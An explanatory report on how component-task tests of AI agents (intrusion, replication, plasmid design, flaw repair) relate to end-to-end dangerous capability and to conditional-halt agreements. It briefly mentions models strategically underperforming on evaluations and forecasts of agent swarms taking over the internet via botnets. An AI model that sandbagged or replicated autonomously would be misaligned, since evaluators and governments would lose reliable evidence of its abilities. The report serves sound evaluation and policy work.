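# Component-task evaluations as early evidence of dangerous end-to-end AI capabilities

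## What are component tests, and what would a halt finding need from them?

A component-task evaluation tests whether an AI system can do one piece of a harmful operation, such as renting a server or stealing a password. Governments and AI companies run these tests to learn about end-to-end capability, the ability to carry out the whole operation without human help. Much of the worry is about network intrusion, biological weapons and autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computers, copies itself onto them and keeps the copies running on its own. Success on the pieces is some evidence that a system could carry out the whole operation. How strong that evidence is, and whether it could justify a decision by states to stop training the most advanced models, depend on how the tests work.

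### How an agent takes a test

The system under test is usually an agent, which is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it act as well as answer. Ordinary software called the scaffold passes the model's instructions to the tools and the results back to the model. Evaluators give the agent a goal and a starting state (some files, a simulated network, an account with a little money in it), let it work until it finishes or runs out of budget, and then check the outcome. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of how people build and test such agents, describes the general scoring method. For each task, the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of its actions, and a verifier scores the result 1 for success or 0 for failure. The success rate is the average score across all tasks.

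Models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat each task. Ten runs per model is the norm in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Evaluators can then report either the share of runs that succeed or "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds. A model that succeeds on only 7% of independent tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. Pass@10 matters more when an attacker can retry without penalty, and the share of successful runs matters more when an agent's first mistake trips an alarm and it may get no second try.

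Scores also depend on elicitation, which is evaluators' efforts to get a model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated tries. AISI compared agents on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, and found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap had narrowed by 2025. A low score can therefore reflect a poor set-up rather than a weak model, and AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

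### Pieces, milestones and the whole

Suppose someone has to travel alone by train to a job interview in a foreign city. They must find a connection, buy a ticket, get to the station, change trains at a junction and find the office. An end-to-end test would be to send them off in the morning and check whether they are in the interview room at ten o'clock. A component task would be to put them in front of a working ticket machine, with money and the name of the destination, and check whether they can buy a ticket. A milestone is a point of progress within the full journey, such as getting off at the junction. An observer who records milestones knows how far the traveller got even if they missed the interview.

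Reaching the junction can be a milestone or the start of a component task, depending on how the traveller gets there. A component task usually begins from a clean state that the tester has prepared. A traveller who reaches the junction during the real journey has to deal with everything that went wrong earlier. For example, the train may have been late, and the ticket may be valid only for a connection that has already left. No test at a ticket machine covers that problem. The tester also gives away part of the solution by placing the traveller in front of the machine, because the traveller no longer has to work out that they need a ticket.

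The composition gap is the difference between success on pieces tested alone and success when the same pieces are chained together. The bottleneck is the piece at which most attempts at the whole operation fail.

AISI found a composition gap in biology. Its evaluators asked models to design plasmids, which are rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. Models released up to October 2025 could find and retrieve the necessary sequences from online databases, even when the instructions did not name the sequences or mention where to look. But they struggled to produce a finished design, for example because they failed to join the sequences in the correct order.

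*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more controlled way to look for such a gap. In one task, an agent must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using a measuring tool that is slightly inaccurate. The sensible method is to measure every block several times and then stack the two tallest. The researchers test height estimation separately, use the result to predict how well the agent would do if it made full use of that skill, and compare the prediction with the tower it builds. An agent can fall short because it measures too few times, even if it has all the skills it needs, so a composition gap doesn't necessarily mean that a further skill is missing.

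Computer security has its own names for tests at the two ends of this spectrum. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It is often a component task as defined here. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where the agent must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI uses both kinds of test.

### Why test pieces at all?

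Testing the whole operation instead of its components is often expensive or unsafe. A full test of network intrusion is possible, but someone has to build a realistic network, pay for long runs and work out afterwards what the agent did. For autonomous replication, a fully realistic test would mean releasing a self-copying system onto the internet, which is what evaluators hope to prevent. Nobody can responsibly run a full test of a biological attack. Simulation helps with some of these problems, but a simulated bank or cloud provider is simplified, so an agent that succeeds against it may fail against a real one.

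An end-to-end score also doesn't show how far an agent got before it failed. Suppose two agents each attempt a ten-step operation twenty times. One fails at the first step every time, and the other completes nine steps every time and fails at the tenth. Both score zero, although the second may be one improvement away from success. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, reports a real example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing a state established earlier in a task, but checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to reach that state at all. Its final score therefore carried little information about how well it could have reused the state. The study recommends measuring overall reliability by end-to-end success and using checkpoints to locate failures.

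Component results are attractive as an early warning because they could provide some lead time, which is the time between the warning and the first full demonstration. They do this if models master the components before anyone sees them complete the whole task.

### Dividing up an operation

Evaluators have to decide what the components are before they can test them. A decomposition lists the components and describes how they depend on each other. A common tool is the fault tree, which safety engineers use to trace an accident back to the events that could cause it. Each branching point in the tree shows whether all of the events below it must happen or any one is enough.

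The train journey has both kinds of branching. The traveller needs a ticket and also needs to reach the station, and skill at one doesn't make up for failure at the other. But they can reach the station by bus, by taxi or on foot, so someone who doesn't know how to hail a taxi may still arrive on time. Break-ins have the same structure. An intruder has to get into the network, but can do so with a stolen password, through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee.

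A decomposition can go wrong in two ways. Evaluators may leave out a component that the operation requires, so a model can pass every test and still be unable to carry out the operation. They may also treat a component as essential because they didn't think of a way around it, and then a model that fails the test may still be dangerous. The second mistake is hard to guard against because overlooking a single route is enough to cause it.

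### Ruling out and ruling in

Component tests are much better at ruling a capability out (showing that a model lacks it) than at ruling it in (showing that the model has it). If an operation requires A, B and C, and a model cannot do B, then it cannot carry out the operation, however good it is at A and C. Failure on B is therefore enough to rule the operation out, provided that B has no substitute and the failure reflects inability. A model can fail at things it is able to do if evaluators elicit its abilities poorly, or if it refuses or deliberately underperforms. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but as of late 2025 it had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

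Passing A, B and C is weaker evidence that the model can do the whole task than failing one of them is that it can't. The task may also require a component that wasn't tested, or the model may be unable to combine the components it has (a composition gap). AISI interprets *RepliBench*, its set of component tests for autonomous replication, in the same way. Failure on some of the tasks is evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but success on all of them does not guarantee that it can.

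Tests of the whole operation have the opposite strengths. An agent that completes the operation unaided under realistic conditions has the capability, whether or not anyone broke the operation into the right components. Failure is less conclusive, because the agent may have been only one step short.

As long as models keep failing at some required piece, a developer can use component tests to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do the harm. Once models pass every piece, that argument no longer works and nothing has yet replaced it, but the tests still don't show that a model can do the whole task. A government that wanted to act on dangerous capabilities would have to decide what to do during this period of uncertainty, which might be long.

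### Halting on a condition

Under a conditional halt, states agree in advance to stop frontier training, the training of the most capable models, once a named capability is found. A halt finding is the formal decision, by the states or their agency, that this condition has been met. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact along these lines, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty. Other proposals limit computation instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors can in principle count operations, but they can only infer a capability from tests, so the parties to a conditional halt need a rule for which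 results are enough.

The agency could issue a halt finding when the capability is absent (a false alarm) or fail to issue one when it is present (a miss). A false alarm would stop an industry needlessly and probably make the next finding harder to enforce.

No agreement with such a trigger is in force as of early December 2026, and recent diplomacy has had other aims. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, none of which is a condition for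 halting: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The principles that King Charles and several AI companies presented on 4 December are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

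### "Now" or "within some months"

Anyone drafting a conditional halt would have to decide whether the agency must find that a particular model has the capability now or that some model will have it within, say, six months. The two findings are easy to confuse because the same alarming test results tend to prompt both.

A full demonstration can establish what an existing model can do, but a forecast about models that nobody has trained yet needs a trend and some reason to think the trend will continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. (He proposes slowing development down, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training.) Testing today's models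 could make this forecast more or less plausible but could not confirm it. A forecaster might start from a trend published by AISI, which found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubled roughly every eight months up to mid-2025. AISI also warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

If the wording requires the agency to find that a model has the capability now, success on component tests is indirect evidence, and it is only as strong as the reasons to believe that the composition gap is small. If the wording lets the agency act on a forecast, the gap can be large, as long as models have tended to complete whole operations a fairly predictable time after passing the component tests. Component results could then support a halt even if the model fails the full test outright.

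A forecast that leads to a halt, however, is harder to check than a finding about a model's present abilities, which further tests of the same model can show to be wrong. If the halt holds, the capable model never appears, and nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the halt worked. Evidence on how far component abilities precede the end-to-end capability therefore has to come from cases in which training continued.

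## How do success rates on parts combine into a success rate for the whole?

How long it takes to get from passing the component tests to completing the whole operation depends partly on arithmetic. If an operation has n steps and every one of them has to succeed, the chain rule of probability gives the chance of completing it:

P(whole) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all the steps before it)

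The chain rule is exact however the steps affect each other, but every factor after the first is a conditional probability. The factor for step 7 is how often the agent succeeds at that step in runs where it has already completed steps 1 to 6 and has to work with whatever they left behind. A component test measures how often it succeeds at step 7 from a state that evaluators have prepared. Anyone who multiplies component scores assumes that these two rates are equal. With that assumption, the chain rule becomes the product rule: P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is a component score. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents' success rates follow this rule.

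Suppose an operation has 32 steps, the length of a simulated network attack discussed later. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing the operation is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, it is about 72.5%.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Number of steps at which the chance is about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
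| 99% | 72.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). An agent with success rate p per step completes H = ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. The formula assumes that p stays constant, that steps are independent and that one error makes the whole run fail.

An evaluator who ran the whole operation ten times would probably see no successes if each step succeeded 80% or 90% of the time, about two at 95%, and about seven at 99%. The whole operation seems to go from impossible to routine as the steps gradually improve. This is because the failure rate per step determines how far an agent gets. Raising each step's success rate from 95% to 99% cuts its failure rate to a fifth, so the agent can complete operations about five times as long.

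It's also hard to tell from a test of one step which row of the table a model belongs in. A model with a true success rate of 95% will pass all ten runs about 60% of the time, and a model with a rate of 99% will do so about 90% of the time. Evaluators can see the difference if they pool all 320 runs (ten for each of 32 steps), because they should expect about 16 failures from the first model and 3 from the second.

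### Limits that hold without independence

Some limits apply however the steps depend on each other. The whole can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, so the lowest step rate is an upper bound. To get a lower bound, add up the failures. Step i fails in a share 1 − pᵢ of runs, and the share of runs with at least one failure can't be larger than the sum of these shares. Therefore:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(whole) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

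If an operation requires 20 pieces and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time, its success rate on the whole operation can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. For example, if each piece fails in exactly five of 100 runs, the failures could all fall in the same five runs, and the agent would complete the operation in the other 95. The failures could also each fall in a different run, in which case the 20 × 5 = 100 failures would leave no successful runs. If the pieces fail independently, the success rate is about 36%.

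A list of 20 such passes is therefore weak evidence about the whole unless there is also reason to believe that failures cluster or are independent. At 99% per piece, the lower bound on success for the whole rises to 80%, close to the 82% expected if failures are independent, so the estimate depends much less on such assumptions. A list that shows only "pass" or "fail" is less informative, because if the pass mark is 50%, a model could pass all 20 pieces and still have a product of about one in a million. Averages can also mislead. A model that always succeeds at 19 pieces and always fails the twentieth averages 95% but never completes the whole.

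The bounds still depend on each p being the rate at which that component succeeds within the whole operation. If testing from clean starting states inflates the component scores, the operation's real success rate can be below even the lower bound.

### What raises the whole above the product

Failures often cluster. Suppose an agent attacks two equally common kinds of network, and completes every step on the first kind but only 90% of steps on the second. Its average success rate is 95% per step, which would give it a 36% chance of completing 20 steps if failures were spread evenly across networks. Because all its failures are on the second kind, it completes 20 steps in 56% of attempts.

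In reliability theory, components are "associated" if, roughly, success at some never makes success at others less likely. Huseby and Dahl prove in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo lecture course, that if a system needs all of its components to work and they are associated, its success rate is at least the product of theirs. For the 20 pieces at 95%, association would therefore raise the lower bound on the overall success rate from 0 to 36%.

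Agents' failures appear to depend heavily on the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. If every run were an independent draw at the rate predicted from the task's length, a system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time. An agent that fails a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its score on tasks of that length would predict.

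Abilities also rise and fall together across models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that scores on every pair of the twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026 were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79. A single statistical component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. A forecaster who has tested a model on only some of the parts can therefore use those results to predict the rest, because a model that does well on some will probably do well on the others. But the correlation across models doesn't justify putting one model's chance of completing the whole task above the product of its measured success rates on the parts, because that depends on whether its failures on different parts occur in the same runs.

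A model with a high general score may still be unable to do one part of an operation, which is enough to stop the operation if there is no way around that part. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but that some models are much stronger in one domain than another. Zhu likewise found that several factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a single factor did.

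Retries can change the result far more. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a 50% chance of at least one success in ten tries, p must be 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%, close to the 7% in the earlier pass@10 example.

Retrying individual steps can help far more than retrying the whole operation. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 steps half the time will complete the operation about once in a million attempts, and five attempts at the whole operation hardly help. If it can try each step five times before moving on, its chance of success per step rises to 97% and its chance of completing the operation to 53%. This works only if the agent notices that a step has failed and the failure hasn't locked an account or alerted a defender.

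The retry formula applies to a single task, but a benchmark score is an average over many. If half the tasks in a set are trivial for a model and the other half are impossible, it solves 50% of them whether it gets one try or ten. A score of 50% within ten tries can therefore come from a model that is unreliable on every task or from one that is completely reliable on half of them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) generalizes the formula by averaging (1 − p)ᵏ over the tasks' different success rates. With enough very hard tasks in the set, the share still unsolved falls only as a power of k.

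Agents can also recover from their own mistakes, but the product rule assumes that any failed step ends the run. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs it analysed. *MASIF* (2026), a study of local errors in multi-agent systems, found that the agent that made the error repaired it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%.

Finally, some pieces are alternatives, such as the three ways into a network mentioned earlier. Suppose a stolen password works 40% of the time, a software flaw 30% and deceiving an employee 20%, and the agent then has to copy some data, which it manages 80% of the time. If the agent can try all three ways in and they are independent, it gets in with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 66%, and completes the operation 53% of the time. An evaluator who assumed all four pieces were necessary would multiply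 their success rates and get 2%.

Huseby and Dahl also give bounds for systems with alternative routes whose components are associated. The whole succeeds at least as often as the product of the success rates along its best route, which here is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. For the upper bound, they take each set of components whose joint failure would make the whole fail, and calculate the chance that at least one member succeeds, treating the members as independent. The whole can't succeed more often than the lowest of these chances, which here is the 66% for getting in.

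### What lowers it

If a decomposition omits a required piece, the product of the success rates is too high by an unknown factor. Twenty pieces with a 99% success rate each give 82% for the whole task, but if the task also requires a twenty-first piece that nobody tested, and the agent manages it one time in ten, the true figure is 8%.

Clean starting states have a similar effect. For example, if an intruder's earlier steps have raised an alarm, the success rate in the chain rule is lower than the success rate in the test.

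Errors may also carry forward inside the agent. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. Models were much more accurate when the researchers tested lookup and addition separately.

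To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Even with a completely correct record, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record mattered. Inserting wrong totals reduced accuracy on new turns further, including in larger models. The errors were therefore not independent, since a mistake made the next one more likely. However, versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when the whole record was wrong. These were 2025 models, and the best reasoning model in the study, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 of these steps in a single turn.

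### A constant rate of failure

Many operations don't divide neatly into steps, so some researchers measure a task's length by the time a human would need to do it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow from a simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing for every minute that a human would need. This is the product rule with arbitrarily small steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), so h acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

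The half-life model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the horizon for 99% success is about one seventieth of it. Ord judged that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter per agent instead of two, though he ran no formal comparison. The measured 80% horizons were somewhat shorter than the model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which presents METR's original data, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Humans departed from the model more clearly. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

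Ord later revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), which drew on a reanalysis that added an exponent, a, to the half-life model. The chance of success becomes 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)ᵃ, where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. If a is 1, this is the original half-life model, and if a is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates of a were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, an agent would complete tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon about 20% of the time, compared with 6% under the half-life model. It would complete tasks a tenth as long as its horizon 84% of the time, compared with 93%.

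But this kind of curve can't show that the risk of failure falls within a task. Suppose that each task has a constant failure rate per minute, and that this rate is lower for some tasks than for others. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes will come from those with low rates, so the overall success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if every task had the same constant rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's type of curve is often compatible with risks that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

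Zhao then used repeated runs to try to tell these apart. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a task will both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. The curve for double successes should therefore look like the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. A larger shift would mean that the failure rate falls during a task, and a smaller one that it rises. No model's 95% interval for the shift lay entirely above one doubling in any of Zhao's main analyses. For five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the intervals from runs in separate batches lay entirely below one doubling, which points towards a rising failure rate. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, no leading model's interval lay entirely below one doubling.

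A rising risk could mean that errors compound, or just that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for humans. Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 were almost equally difficult for AI systems, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell these two explanations apart.

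The disagreement matters when someone uses success rates on pieces to estimate the success rate on a whole. Suppose an agent succeeds at one-hour pieces 90% of the time and the whole operation takes eight hours. With a constant failure rate, it completes the operation 43% of the time. With an exponent of 0.6, it does so 69% of the time, and with an exponent of 1.5, 9% of the time. The exponent of 1.5 is close to the median that Zhao's basic analysis implies for the later data.

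### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed how much redesigning the system around a model can change the arithmetic. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models had tried to produce the whole sequence without outside help, and their success had collapsed beyond five or six disks. A model that makes one error in a thousand moves would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of completing the 20-disk sequence.

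Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh instance of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each instance received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, so no long record of past errors could mislead it. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without error.

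The calculation behind the vote is short. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the correct answer reaches a lead of v votes first with probability

pᵛ / (pᵛ + (1 − p)ᵛ)

With p = 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting all million moves right is about 99.9%. At p = 99%, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle, but a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

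A low product of component scores is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the whole task, because the product estimates the success rate for only one way of running the model. A developer who relied on it to rule out the million-step task would have been wrong, since a cheap model already on the market could do that task when run another way.

However, the method works only under demanding conditions. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and their puzzle divides into moves that each have one correct answer. An intruder in an unfamiliar network must work out the steps itself and often has several reasonable next moves, so votes may not converge. The correct answer must also be more likely than any wrong one, or voting makes the result worse. Finally, voting must happen often enough. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally increased the number of steps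 a model could carry out in a single turn. Based on the formulas in the million-step study, the reason may be that when each vote covers a long sequence of steps, two complete sequences rarely match, and the computation needed to reach a decision grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

Errors also have to be close to independent across votes. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Errors on other tasks are less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) points out that three voters who are always right or wrong together are no more accurate than one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured error correlations between open-weight models from different developers and calculated their effect on agents that are 80% accurate.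 Even with unlimited voters, a majority vote would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors. Over 20 required steps, an 80% agent working alone would succeed about 1% of the time. Unlimited voting at each step would raise that to about 42% if 21% of the errors remained, but only to about 2% if 90% remained.

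## Do results on parts match results on the whole when the same agents take both tests?

The product rule predicts an agent's success rate on a whole task by multiplying its success rates on the parts. Researchers have checked it by testing the same agents on both the parts and the whole, for small computer tasks, software repair, scientific research and simulated break-ins. Sometimes the prediction was within a few percentage points of the actual rate. In other cases it was much too low, because agents took routes the testers hadn't listed, or much too high, because agents did worse on the parts when they had to do all of them.

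### Google DeepMind's milestone method

In 2024, AI agents rarely completed the dangerous tasks that evaluators gave them, and a string of failures doesn't show how small the chance of success is. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about that many attempts to see one success. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such small chances with fewer attempts.

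DeepMind's milestone method divides a task into pieces that the agent must complete in a fixed order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each piece as if it had completed the earlier ones, run it several times and multiply the pieces' success rates. DeepMind calls the pieces milestones, but they are component tasks because the agent starts each one from a prepared state.

Testing the pieces of a task separately gives more information from a limited number of runs. Suppose a task has two pieces and an agent succeeds at each 5% of the time, so that it completes the task once in 400 attempts. In 100 full attempts, only about five would reach the second piece. Testing each piece 100 times takes about the same resources, since each is only part of the task, and it reduces the variance of the estimated completion rate by a factor of 9.5.

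If the agent fails every attempt at a part of the task, the testers bring in a human expert. At each step, the agent generates several possible actions, and the testers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. The expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more bits of help the agent has received, and each bit halves the estimated chance that it would have succeeded alone.

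Other researchers tested both methods later in 2024 on ten small tasks with two to eight steps each, such as debugging a script or following clues through a series of folders. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran each whole task and each piece 100 times to compare the estimates with actual success rates.

The milestone method estimated success rates well when a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every step, in order. Its estimates averaged 44% across the ten tasks, and the actual rates averaged 46%. Nine of the ten actual rates fell within the method's 97.5% confidence interval.

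The method did badly when only the final answer counted. The actual success rates averaged 58%, and seven of the ten were above the upper end of the interval. In the folder task, for example, the estimate was 39%, but the agent got the right final answer 79% of the time. Agents often solved a task without going through the listed steps in order, and the method leaves out such solutions. For a dangerous capability, the final result is what matters, however the agent reached it.

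The method suits tasks whose steps have only one sensible order, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which was one of DeepMind's tests. But a programmer can fix several bugs in any order, and Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define milestones for a self-spreading computer program.

Testers also have to choose the state in which the agent starts each piece. In the 2024 experiment, they normally copied it from a random run in which the agent had completed the previous piece. On the hardest task, modifying a small program twice, only 7 of 100 runs completed the first piece, and all seven produced poor work. The resulting estimate for the whole task was 0.1%, while the actual rate was 1%. When the researchers started the second piece from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%. These figures imply that the agent's success rate on the second piece rose from 1 or 2% to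 about 60% because it started from better work. The actual rate is based on a single success in 100 runs, so it is hard to tell how wrong either estimate was. But the choice between two reasonable starting states changed the estimate about 40-fold. In other early trials, human-written starting states made estimates too low.

The expert-help score hardly tracked success. In the easiest of the ten tasks, the agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, and it succeeded 96% of the time. The expert-help estimate was 0.4%, lower than the 0.8% estimate for the hardest task. The method counts one bit of help even when the expert picks the first action on the list, so eight trivial steps reduce the estimate to 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. No formula for converting bits into probabilities can fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it as many bits as a hard one.

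The researchers proposed that the expert instead work out what share of the suggested actions would make progress, and that testers multiply these shares. This method gave 98% for the doubling task. It was less accurate elsewhere, giving 24% for a task that the agent completed 58% of the time. The researchers had not yet tried it on many tasks with very low success rates, which are the ones evaluators would need it for.

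### Finding and repairing software flaws

Software flaws allow a comparison on a much larger scale. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, built a benchmark from 920 real flaws in 139 open-source projects. In the repair test, an agent receives an input that makes a program crash, along with a log of the crash, and has to fix the flaw. In the end-to-end test, it receives only the program's code and the tools to build it. It must find a flaw, produce an input that triggers a crash and write a fix. Automatic checks then establish whether:

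1. the agent's input crashes the original program;
2. the fix stops that crash;
3. the fixed program still passes the project's own tests;
4. the fix also stops the crash caused by the historical flaw on which the task is based.

Shi and colleagues count an agent as successful if it passes the first three checks, which means it has found and repaired a real flaw. The fourth check tests whether that flaw is the one people had found earlier. Large programs often contain several flaws, so many successful agents fail this check.

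Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws in the repair test but passed the fourth check in only 7.6% of end-to-end tasks. Comparing these two figures overstates the composition gap, since Opus 4.5 found and repaired some flaw in 19.2% of tasks. The product in the table below is the share of tasks in which the agent found a crash multiplied by its repair-test score. All agents had up to $10 and 90 minutes per task.

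| Agent | Repair test | Found a crash | Product | Found and repaired a flaw | Repaired the historical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 20.5% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 14.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 17.7% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 33.4% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
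| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% |

The first four agents took an initial set of 615 tasks and the other three took all 920, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the tasks.

The product is always within 7 percentage points of the observed rate. Opus 4.5's success rate drops from 82% to 19% mainly because finding a flaw is hard, and the repair test skips that step. However, this is an easy test for the product rule because it involves only two parts, and the rate for finding crashes comes from the end-to-end runs. The comparison therefore shows only whether agents repair flaws they found as well as flaws testers gave them.

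The direction of the difference depends on the model. Sonnet 4.5 passed the repair test on 77% of tasks but repaired only 59% of the flaws it found itself, while GPT-5.4 passed on 87% of tasks and repaired 97% of the flaws it found. Newer models may do better on their own discoveries because agents tend to find the easier flaws and already understand a flaw once they have worked out how to trigger it. Older models may have had too little money left for the repair, since more than half of Opus 4.5's runs hit the $10 limit. Shi and colleagues did not test these explanations.

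All the flaws were already public, so models could have been remembering them from their training data. But the two models checked for this, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, did not do significantly better on flaws disclosed before their training data ended than on later ones.

### Long scientific workflows

Research projects have many more steps. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gave agents projects in AI and language processing. Each agent received a research question and a detailed description of the work, and had to write code, run experiments and deliver a report. A language model checked the output against a list of required items, typically 10 to 15 per project.

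The best early agent completed about 70% of the items in both a standard set of 40 projects and a harder set of 40, but it fully completed none of the standard projects and only one of the harder ones. Another agent, which completed about 65% of the items, fully completed two standard projects and one harder one. Bragg and colleagues attribute the low number of full completions to compounding failures, since an agent with an independent 70% chance of completing each item would complete all of ten items only about 3% of the time. Their data fit that explanation, but many other rules would also predict zero, one or two successes in 40.

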